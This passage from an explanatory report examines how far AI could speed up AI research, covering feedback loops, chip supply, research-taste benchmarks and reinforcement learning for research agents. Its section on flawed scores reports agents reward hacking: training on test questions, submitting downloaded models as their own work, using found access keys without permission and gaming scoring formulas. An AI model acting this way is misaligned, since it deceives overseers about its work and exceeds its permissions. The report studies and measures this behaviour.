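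Companies already improve finished models without starting again, by training them further on particular tasks or giving them better tools. According to a review cited in Forethought's main paper on the software feedback loop, one such technique often improves performance in a particular field as much as using five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using a hundred times would. Nobody has shown that these gains keep accumulating when techniques are added to the same model, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either improving finished models or making training more efficient can go.

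Ord doubts that the quickest feedback loops would produce much progress on their own. An AI agent might rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but if the underlying model never changed, it would probably soon run out of improvements. Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up while automation shortened each round of improvement, then settle at a fast but steady rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their rounds take, which would show how much shortening is still to come.

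### Dividing research among millions of workers

A factory owner can make twice as many goods by duplicating the workers, machines and land. Research is different, because a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and their results can be combined. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that most models of automated research neglect this constraint.

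The standard equation allows for some duplication of work through the exponent λ. But it assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage however many there already are. This implies that enough researchers could make any improvement in ten minutes. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Its engineers would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and no number of extra engineers with today's tools could do that in ten minutes.

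Trammell therefore puts a ceiling on how much research labour is useful at once:

effective research labour = min(L, P)

Here L is the available research labour, and P is the most labour that current methods of dividing and combining work can use. Trammell calls these methods "parallelization technology". They include software for coordinating teams of AI agents, and would include a simulator good enough for the factory's engineers to test many changes at once.

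As an illustration, suppose that P grows in proportion to A^φ, where A is algorithmic efficiency and φ (phi) describes how quickly better technology raises the ceiling. Once AI does all the research, L grows in step with A. If φ is below 1, P eventually becomes the smaller of the two, and then

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λφ − β)

This gives Trammell's three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the feedback loop works as in the standard model. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but takes longer to do so. If it rises more slowly still, automation can raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. With the values Chan and colleagues use (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), and with the ceiling limiting research from the start, the results are:

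| φ | Time until software research is ten times as fast | Gain in efficiency needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 0.9 | 25 months | 10,000-fold |
| 0.8 | 4.6 years | about a billionfold |
| 0.72 or less | never | |

At φ = 0.8, software might well reach its limits before the pace increased tenfold. Nobody has measured φ, and small differences in it matter a great deal. φ also weakens the inference from past data, because returns to research (r) above 1 would be necessary but no longer sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration.

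Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a ceiling. The first is that training runs and experiments consist partly of calculations that need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but finishing each one sooner takes faster chips or other technical advances. Forethought's plan for shortening training could fail for the same reason, because it works only if companies can split the calculations among enough chips. The second reason is that a million AI researchers have to coordinate to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and spread themselves across promising directions.

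Coordination may be much easier for AI than for people. New copies of a model start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment records. Trammell accepts that replacing people with AI could therefore raise the ceiling greatly, though only once. If so, the ceiling might not limit research until well after automation, perhaps after AGI. Trammell's argument is a stronger objection to endless acceleration than to a burst large enough to bring AGI forward.

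AI researchers could also become better or faster instead of more numerous. In the simulation by Davidson and Houlden, most of the immediate speed-up comes from faster thinking and would remain even if the extra copies were useless. But this assumes that faster thinking can make up for the time spent waiting for experiments. Trammell also expects companies to make copies of a model less alike. Their biases are now highly correlated, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

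Chan and colleagues, who cite Trammell's work, accept that the standard models may fail for very large amounts of research labour. To find out at what point they fail, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. But NanoGPT is quick to train, so researchers would learn more about coordination than about waiting for large training runs.

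### How fast the supply of chips can grow

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of new AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The figures do not yet include Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin.

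A leading company can increase its training compute faster than the world's chip supply grows for a while, by buying a larger share of the chips or using more of its chips for training. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but that contribution will end when runs stop getting longer.

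The early growth was so fast partly because the factories already existed. Before ChatGPT, they made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips fairly easily. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how this spare capacity is running out. It cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's output of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. It also reports that many people expect AI to use most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030, after which computing power could not keep growing at the current rate.

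From then on, more chips would require more factories, which take years to build, equip with specialised machines and bring up to full output. Memory comes from separate factories with their own delays, and data centres need power stations and connections to the grid. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time from planning a project to using it. On past trends, a company would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

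This estimate applies mainly to a company's total supply of chips. The largest training runs could keep growing faster than the total if companies gave them a larger share, but that would leave fewer chips for experiments and AI researchers. In its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI judged that computing power could keep growing on trend until 2030, but listed shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons it might not.

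### AI that helps to make chips

AI could speed up the supply of computing power through two further feedback loops, both slower than the one in software. In the first, AI designs better chips, existing factories make them, and the new chips run more AI. Ord describes a 1985 model of this loop by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Suppose AI did all the work of improving chips, and the first doubling of their speed took two years. The AI would then work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. In the model, speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord objects that chips keep getting harder to improve, and that new ones take time to manufacture however quickly AI designs them.

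Better chips also account for only a small part of the growth in training compute. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.35-fold a year, improvements in computing power per dollar account for about a fifth of the 4.5-fold yearly growth in the first section's example. If AI doubled the rate of improvement and the new chips were available immediately, AGI would arrive about half a year sooner. If the chips took two years to reach data centres, it would arrive about four months sooner.

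In the second loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by building factories, memory plants and power stations. This could eventually matter more than better designs, but it requires construction and robots that can do much of the physical work. New manufacturing methods could take even longer. Ord suggests that designing a successor to EUV lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, is part of a feedback loop that takes decades.

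The loops could also strengthen each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the model, growth becomes infinite within six years. A software-driven intelligence explosion might take only months, so the hardware loops would shorten the path to AGI most if the software loop turned out to be weak.

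### If chip growth slowed or stopped

The first section's formula shows how much of a speed-up in software research would remain if the chip supply stopped keeping pace. The table gives the number of years until AGI, which is 5.3 at the present pace.

| Growth of training compute | Software research as now | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year | 5.3 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
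| 2.5-fold a year | 6.9 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| None | 12.6 | 4.2 | 1.3 |

If training compute stopped growing today, software research would have to go 2.4 times as fast for AGI to still arrive in 5.3 years. With a tenfold speed-up, the halt in compute growth would hardly delay AGI, as noted in the first section. Davidson and Houlden's estimates already assume a fixed stock of chips.

But the table treats software progress as independent of chips. In the previous section's pessimistic case, 88% of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from training larger models, so halting the growth of training compute would stop that gain too. Even if AI sped up the remaining 12% tenfold, AGI would be 10.5 years away, about twice as long as at the present pace.

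If growth in the supply of chips slowed only after about 2030, the slowdown would come too late to affect forecasts of AGI before then. It would matter much more if AI took over research only in the 2030s, because the software feedback loop would have to start with little help from new chips.

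## Whether AI systems can judge which research is worth doing

A company that can't get more chips can still learn more from the ones it has by running better experiments. This takes research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile problems and experiments and reading the results correctly. When chips are scarce, better taste is the main way for smarter AI to get more out of research. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) quotes a passage on this from the influential scenario forecast *AI 2027*, which predicts sharply diminishing returns unless AI becomes better at selecting experiments.

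A researcher whose better taste halves the compute needed for each result has, in effect, twice as many chips. Taste therefore multiplies K, the experiment compute in the formula for how well labour can replace compute. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, 100 times the labour only doubles the pace of research. If the AI researchers also need only a tenth of the compute for each result, research runs at 18 times its original pace.

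Research taste includes choosing a problem, predicting which experiments will be worthwhile, picking the next experiment and interpreting its result. An AI system can be good at one of these and poor at another. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues noted that benchmarks mostly covered software engineering and neglected generating and ranking ideas. Newer tests have begun to cover these skills, but mainly for work done after someone has chosen the problem.

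### Choosing experiments on a fixed budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well 20 models and human experts run a series of experiments on a given problem. To separate judgement from programming skill, it split the work between two roles. The Researcher, the model or person being tested, decides what to try and describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. Each Researcher gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and up to 120 hours in total to reach the best score it can.

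Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published a similar, unused one. It asks the Researcher to pick 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The score depends on how well a small model trained on the selection predicts good text in every language. The Researcher has to decide how to filter out spam and, because the pool holds about a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu, how often to repeat the Zulu pages.

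The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature before they started, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

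Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and results varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. Another year at the faster rate would be equivalent to having 16 times the experiment compute, whereas the computing power of new AI chips grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

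This is the most direct support so far for the view that intelligence can make up for a shortage of chips. With σ at 0.5 and 100 times the labour, a multiplier of 2.3 would make research 4.5 times as fast as now, instead of twice. In the first section's example, AGI would then be 2.1 years away instead of 3.7. This assumes that a skill measured on one chip carries over to all of a company's research.

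However, the quality of the models' final results has not accelerated. Measured against the experts' results, it has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. The difference may arise because scores level off late in a run, so a slightly better model reaches the expert's score much sooner. Even Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models tested, improved its solution after the 30th hour in only 43% of its runs. Taste of this kind may therefore save a lot of computing on results that experts could already get, but help less with results they could not.

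The 40-hour budget also leaves out the computing a model uses to think. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or its current experiment had finished. It began to predict results and to write down when it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38% and its total cost by 53%, though the efficiency gain could have been due to chance. Thinking can replace some experiments, but in a company whose agents and experiments share the same chips, this saves less computing than the multiplier implies.

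### Deciding what a result means

Two training runs with identical settings can give different scores because training involves random choices. The strongest experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement that was smaller. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom gave up on an idea partway through.

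These habits do less harm on TasteVal than they might elsewhere, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the scoring to have little noise. A company could require its agents to repeat important experiments, which would use more chips but might remove much of the problem.

AI systems' weakness at working out why something went wrong may be harder to fix. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A bug in AI research often shows up only as a disappointing score, which a bad idea would also produce. A system that can't tell a bug from a bad idea will drop good ideas and waste compute on bad ones.

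Performance also varies widely between tasks that sound similar. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. They succeeded 46% of the time on research tasks that take two to four hours. A model that scores high for taste may therefore still be unable to complete a project, which also requires the skills that TasteVal assigns to the Coder.

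### Predicting results

A researcher who could predict every result would not need to run experiments. To see how close models come to this, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from their main study and asked models to predict each score from a description of the experiment and the scores of earlier ones. They measured the error relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next.

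Guessing that the score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different scores. The best models' errors are about halfway between the two. At the current rate of improvement, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

That is slow progress for a skill that should be central to choosing experiments, and it makes a three-month doubling time harder to explain. Small gains in prediction may save a lot of compute, or the models may be getting more efficient in another way, such as starting from better methods in the literature.

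Predicting which of two ideas will work better is easier than predicting an exact score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which idea would do better on benchmarks, in some cases outperforming human experts. The paper also cites evidence from Anthropic that AI is sometimes better than people at judging which next steps are worth taking.

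Even a mediocre forecaster could be useful. Suppose one idea in ten works, and an AI system approves 80% of the good ideas and 40% of the bad ones. Of every 100 ideas, it would approve 8 good ones and 36 bad ones. A company that tested only the approved ideas would run 5.5 experiments for each success instead of 10, but it would miss a fifth of the good ideas. That loss would outweigh the savings if the missed ideas included one as important as the transformer.

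### Choosing the problem

In the tests so far, people have chosen the problem for the AI, including when Anthropic set Claude agents to work on an AI safety problem in April 2026. Chan and colleagues report that AI has found better solutions than human experts to one such problem. Finding a good solution to a chosen problem is evidence of tactical taste, which *TastyBench* compares to choosing how to climb a mountain. Strategic taste concerns which problems to work on.

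Strategic taste is hard to test because there is no agreed list of the right problems. One approach is to test whether an AI system prefers the same research proposals as experienced researchers do. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, from August 2026, does this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all generated by a Claude model. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with them 77% of the time.

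A score of 60% is close to guessing. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well on 92 pairs about 4% of the time. But the experts' first scores also matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the experts discussed the proposals and Anthropic dropped scores they felt unsure about. A reader objected in the online discussion of *TASTE* that the models had no such chance to discuss and revise their judgements, and one of the benchmark's creators confirmed this. The result may show that models lack taste, or that nobody can reliably judge a research proposal from its description.

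Another approach is to compare AI's choices with what researchers went on to do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. They then compared the proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Because the test scores proposals by their similarity to researchers' work, a brilliant idea that nobody had in 2026 would count against a model.

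*TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gains citations as a stand-in for its importance. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 200 papers from early 2024 this way and asked models to predict which approaches would prove useful. They concluded that *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, which is also the title of one version. Citations partly measure fashion, and the test dates from December 2025, when the faster trend on TasteVal was just beginning.

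Models also did badly when METR asked them to design new tests of AI for its November 2026 update, as the section on narrow abilities described. Newsroom America reported that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised by the result. However, an automated system had earlier generated an idea, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading AI conference. Workshops usually have lower standards for acceptance than the conferences that host them.

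Critics who expect a modest speed-up take these results as evidence that people will keep choosing the problems for some time. How much that would slow research depends on how long the choosing takes. If it takes 2% of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, projects could still go 50 times as fast. The critics' case is stronger if people must repeatedly step in to change direction, as they often do when early results are disappointing.

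### New ideas

The critics can also point to a lack of originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' solutions by how much they departed from published work. Most of the less efficient runs ended with a standard method whose settings the model had adjusted. In the more efficient runs, models mostly combined several known methods. Neither the 540 solutions nor about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained a component that was new to the literature.

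The human experts didn't invent anything either. They combined known methods in 72% of their solutions, adjusted a standard method in 20% and changed the structure of a known method in 8%. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether AI could produce one.

It still limits what we can conclude from the three-month doubling time. Gundlach and colleagues traced most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to a couple of ideas, above all the transformer. If future gains also depend on rare inventions, a model that keeps improving at combining known methods could use up the available combinations, and progress would then slow. If future gains come mostly from better data and many small refinements, as Epoch AI suspects recent ones did, the skill TasteVal measures is much closer to what a company needs.

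### Work without a score

Researchers on TasteVal can check their score after every experiment, but real research seldom has such a clear measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made harder versions of four tasks, in which they told the model that its work would be scored but not how. The models usually built their own tests.

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden |
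|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score from the models cut their efficiency by roughly half. With only four tasks, even a drop that large could be due to chance. The comparison with the experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores.

With the score hidden, the newer model kept 49% of its efficiency and the older one 40%. There is therefore no sign that the loss grows as models improve, as it should if AI will advance quickly only at measurable work. If hiding the score continued to cut efficiency by about half while efficiency doubled every three months, work without a visible score would lag by only about three months. Two models and four tasks are too few to establish this. The tasks also still had a score, though a hidden one, so the result may not apply to research that has none, such as a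 project to find out what intelligence consists of.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because their creators need to mark the answers automatically. He compares the task length that benchmark scores suggest AI can complete 80% of the time with the length it manages inside companies. The benchmark figure is 33 times the figure at OpenAI and 41 times the figure at Google. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because people had completed the tasks in METR's original benchmark, while some of the tasks that staff give to agents may be impossible. But a gap anywhere near that size means that a model can beat experts on clear-cut test tasks and still need a lot of help with ordinary research.

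### Long projects and large training runs

A TasteVal run lasts five days at most, and scoring a solution typically takes less than ten minutes. In a months-long project, a researcher may have to question the original goal, remember why earlier attempts failed and decide when to stop. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

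Anthropic has released stronger models since then. Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of METR's November update that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that measuring how long people take on a month-long project requires paying them for a month.

The difference in scale is even larger. Developing and training the Olmo 3 models took about 200,000 times as much chip time as one TasteVal run, and the leading companies' models take far more. Part of a senior researcher's skill is guessing which results from small models will hold at that scale. TasteVal can't measure that skill, because each solution only has to work at the scale at which the Researcher developed it. TasteVal also allows only one experiment at a time, while a company runs many in parallel. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that models may be improving even faster at planning parallel experiments.

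AI companies could test judgement at large scale by having models and senior staff predict, before each big training run, which changes will help. Gathering enough predictions would take a long time because a company makes only a few such runs a year. Each run also combines many changes, so a good overall result doesn't show whose predictions were right.

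## Slow and unclear feedback as a limit on training research agents

AI companies taught their models to code partly by having them practise on problems that a program could check, and they could try to teach research judgement the same way. But an agent gets far fewer lessons from research than from coding, and each one is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues, however, think AI may well master AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it.

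### Learning from answers that a program can check

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A company gives a model a problem, such as a function to write, and has it produce perhaps eight answers. A program tests and scores each answer. The training algorithm compares each score with the average of the eight, then adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem.

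The model can learn without anyone explaining why an answer worked, but it needs a great many attempts. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup with 100 rounds of training, 32 problems per round and eight answers per problem, for a total of 25,600 answers. If each answer takes a minute to check, 256 machines can check them all in under two hours.

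Now suppose the problem is to propose a change that improves a language model. Checking a proposal requires training the model with the change. Lin and colleagues estimate that this takes about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip, even for a model with only 486 million parameters. Checking 25,600 proposals would take about 1.15 million chip-hours and cost over $16 million.

### Why research results are hard to learn from

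Delayed feedback can train an agent to favor fast programs over better ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small model on machine-learning competitions, where it wrote programs to train other models. Many copies worked at once, and the algorithm learned from each result as it arrived, so a program that took one minute would provide ten times as many results to learn from as an equally common program that took ten minutes. On one task, the agent ended up writing programs that ran in less than a second, although slower ones scored better.

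Yang and colleagues stopped the agent from favouring fast programs by weighting each result by the time it took. This makes slow results count for more, but it doesn't make them arrive sooner. A company that trains a large model every three months still learns only four times a year whether its big decisions were right.

A result may also fail to hold at a larger scale. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) used small models trained on 25 collections of text to predict which collections would be best for a model with a billion parameters. Some benchmarks ranked the collections in much the same order at both sizes, but others did not. Benchmarks tended to be reliable when the differences between models' scores were much larger than the fluctuations in a model's score during training. The problem is harder for companies, whose largest models have far more than a billion parameters.

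Finally, a project's outcome doesn't show which decisions produced it. Suppose an agent makes 40 decisions over a month and ends up with a better model. Simple reinforcement learning would reward all 40, including the ones that wasted a week. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the immediate result of an experiment can mislead. A failure may rule out a wrong hypothesis and make a later success possible, while an early gain may lead to a dead end.

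### How many runs it takes to detect an improvement

Researchers can easily mistake the random variation between identical training runs for an improvement. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project whose researchers had been comparing training recipes as if this variation were zero. When they repeated one recipe with different random starts, the variation between runs was roughly twice the uncertainty that researchers usually report.

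The standard deviation measures how far a typical run falls from the average. If *d* is the true improvement divided by the standard deviation, then

runs needed of each version ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs. The table uses Lin and colleagues' 45 chip-hours per run and compares each research result with a coding task that one machine can check in a minute.

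| True improvement, in standard deviations | Runs of each version | Chip-hours for both versions | Coding answers checked in the same machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1,440 | 86,400 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 5,670 | 340,200 |
| 0.25 | 252 | 22,680 | 1,360,800 |

A company could therefore check 86,400 coding answers in the time it takes to confirm that one fairly large research improvement is real. The difference in cost is even larger, because coding checks usually run on cheaper machines.

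Training doesn't require this much certainty about each idea, though. If a company runs each version only once, the better one will score higher 76% of the time when the improvement is one standard deviation, and 64% of the time when it is half that. Over thousands of ideas, many of the errors cancel out, so noisy results are still useful for training. But the noise makes each result less informative, and each one takes 2,700 times as much machine time as a coding check.

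Some noise in test scores is easy to remove because a model can retake a test without further training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on small mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises the score by about 3 points. Averaging 25 attempts would cut a standard deviation of 5 points to 1.

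Removing noise from training itself takes more compute, because it normally requires more training runs. Heineman and colleagues partly avoided this by averaging the scores of several snapshots from a single run, which made small models better predictors of how large ones perform. Measuring how well a model predicts text instead of how many questions it gets right also helped, as did dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Some benchmarks became more reliable with fewer than half their questions.

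### Cheaper and clearer signals

Researchers can train models of several sizes, plot their scores against training compute and extend the trend, instead of testing an idea on one small model. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) notes that this requires a set of completed runs. Another technique predicts a run's final result from its early progress, so a company can stop runs that are likely to do poorly.

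Heineman and colleagues used models with up to 3.2 billion parameters to predict the benchmark scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. On several benchmarks, the predictions were off by about 2–3%. That is accurate enough to tell whether a large run is going badly, but maybe not to choose between two methods whose scores differ by 1%.

Another approach is to learn from experiments that have already been run. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected records of 2,653 experiments, which had used 171,862 chip-hours. They asked a language model to predict how much each new change would help, then compared its ranking with the real one. The average rank correlation (where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship) was 0.51 without the records and 0.77 when the model was given records of other experiments on the same system.

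Records from other systems helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate set of tests. They can also lead to wrong predictions. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon, a technique for adjusting a model's parameters, would improve a small model called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The variant made Nanochat worse because Nanochat already used Muon. The language model predicted the loss almost exactly without any records.

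Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on one system and found that the worst model with records of past experiments predicted better than the best model without them. Such records could give the leading companies a large advantage, because these companies have run many more experiments and can keep the records private.

Lin and colleagues, several of whom were also on Wang's team, used such predictions to train an agent. Each time the agent proposed a change, a second model predicted how much it would help, and that prediction served as the reward. This let the agent practise on about 25,000 proposals while the researchers ran only 200 real experiments. The whole process cost about $56,000.

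The trained agent, a fairly small open model, made proposals that helped 2.6 times as much on average as those from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. It also did well on a family of language models that the researchers had left out of its training. But in the main tests on standard language models, 39% of its proposals still made things worse, down from 70% before training. The experiments involved single changes to small models, so they don't show that the same approach would teach an agent to run a long project.

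The approach also failed when the researchers stopped checking the predictions against new experiments. At first, the predictor chose the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end of training this had fallen to 37%, worse than chance, because the agent had learned to propose whatever the predictor overrated. For example, the agent often proposed a change to Nanochat that the predictor rated highly but that made it worse. When Lin and colleagues periodically tested the highest-rated proposals and gave the results to the predictor, it was still right 61% of the time at the end of training.

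Predictions can also help with the problem of deciding which decisions deserve credit. Samanta and colleagues trained a model to forecast, before each decision, how much more progress a project would make. In simplified form,

credit for a decision = immediate gain + forecast afterwards − forecast before

Suppose the forecast is 0.3 before an experiment. The experiment fails, so there is no immediate gain, but it rules out a wrong explanation and the forecast rises to 0.4, so the decision to run the experiment earns a credit of 0.1.

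The agents trained on scores that were quick and easy to compute, and the researchers judged their final work with a separate evaluation that the agents never saw. In one version, a single model made both the forecasts and the decisions. After training, it solved 60 of 100 tasks on finding a formula to fit data, up from 50, and 10 of 100 physics tasks, up from 8. On tasks about identifying cause and effect, its score fell from 76 to 48. A different version of the training raised that score to 84. The method can work, but its results vary too much for a company to rely on it yet.

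AI graders can give feedback on qualities that a score misses. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), agents created tests for other agents, and an AI judge assessed whether each test was sound. One agent's first three tests looked equally easy because the model that wrote them got a perfect score every time, but the judge found that the first failed all five quality criteria and the third failed only two. In another case, the answers had leaked into files that the test-takers could read. A high score could result from either a leaked answer or an easy question, and a grader can tell which by reading the files. But if the grader's opinion becomes the reward, the agent may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, as Lin and colleagues' agent did with the predictor.

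The easiest remedy would be for skills learned in mathematics and coding to carry over to research. The controlled test of chat and mathematics training described earlier found that skills carried over only partly. In work a little closer to research, Samanta and colleagues trained an agent to make decisions in three kinds of task and tested it on a fourth, working out causes, where it solved 84 tasks instead of 76. That is encouraging, but the agent had already learned to forecast progress on the fourth kind, so the skill did not carry over to a wholly unfamiliar kind of task.

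### Agents that exploit a flawed score

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, including cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), automated research is especially prone to it because agents have many possible actions, broad permissions and often vague goals. Yang and colleagues saw a simple case in a competition to find the words in a tweet that express its mood. Instead of using machine learning, their agent programmed the scoring formula and searched the test tweets for the phrases that would score best.

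*PostTrainBench* documents agents breaking rules in an AI research task. The agents had to train a language model to do well on a particular benchmark. The model had learned from text but had not yet learned to follow instructions. The rules forbade the agents to train on the test questions or submit a different model. Some trained on the test questions anyway. Others downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own work, or used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission.

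The best agent scored 23.2%, while the official finished models scored 51.1%. Submitting a finished model could therefore more than double an agent's score without any research. If a company used that score as a reward, it would train its agents to download finished models.

In other cases it is harder to tell a hack from a discovery. According to Li and colleagues, METR watched agents attempt a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and some of them stopped training the moment the model reached the target. METR needed help from the contest's maintainer to separate fragile gains like these from real improvements. In a similar contest in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents repeatedly changed the model so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers closed that loophole by rewriting the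 final test to reveal only one word at a time.

Closing loopholes one by one works only if someone notices them. Li and colleagues asked eight AI models to find the cheating in 169 records of research agents' work. A typical record contained 264 commands, only one of which was part of a hack. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false accusations. Li and colleagues had inserted most of the hacks themselves, because agents rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Clear instructions therefore seem to help, though the rules of PostTrainBench did not stop every agent. Better agents may also find subtler loopholes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often than before.

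### Whether weak feedback blocks progress or redirects it

Slow and unclear feedback has not stopped AI from getting better at research. The best models have improved quickly on TasteVal, although outsiders don't know how companies trained them. Lin and colleagues show that an agent can learn from a few hundred real experiments if it has a good enough predictor. Either result would be hard to explain if learning to do research required as many real tests as learning to code.

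AI will probably take longer to learn to make decisions whose results arrive only after months or depend on very large models. A predictor can't learn much about these decisions until someone has made many of them and recorded the results. AI could still learn to make them eventually, perhaps by generalising from smaller projects, but neither Lin nor Samanta tested this.

The best-supported effect is that training pushes agents towards work that is quick to test and easy to score. Si and colleagues trained an agent on the results of real experiments, testing 128 ideas at a time on up to 1,024 chips. The agent's average idea improved, but its best idea did not. Versions of two simple changes to the language model made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. Ambitious ideas were more likely to crash, and crashes received no reward, so the agent learned to avoid such ideas.

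Companies can reduce this effect. Lin and colleagues gave their agent a bonus for unusual approaches and penalised repetition, and both its best and its average proposals improved. But the bonus only encourages variety among changes that the predictor can score, so it wouldn't reward an idea whose benefits take a year to appear.

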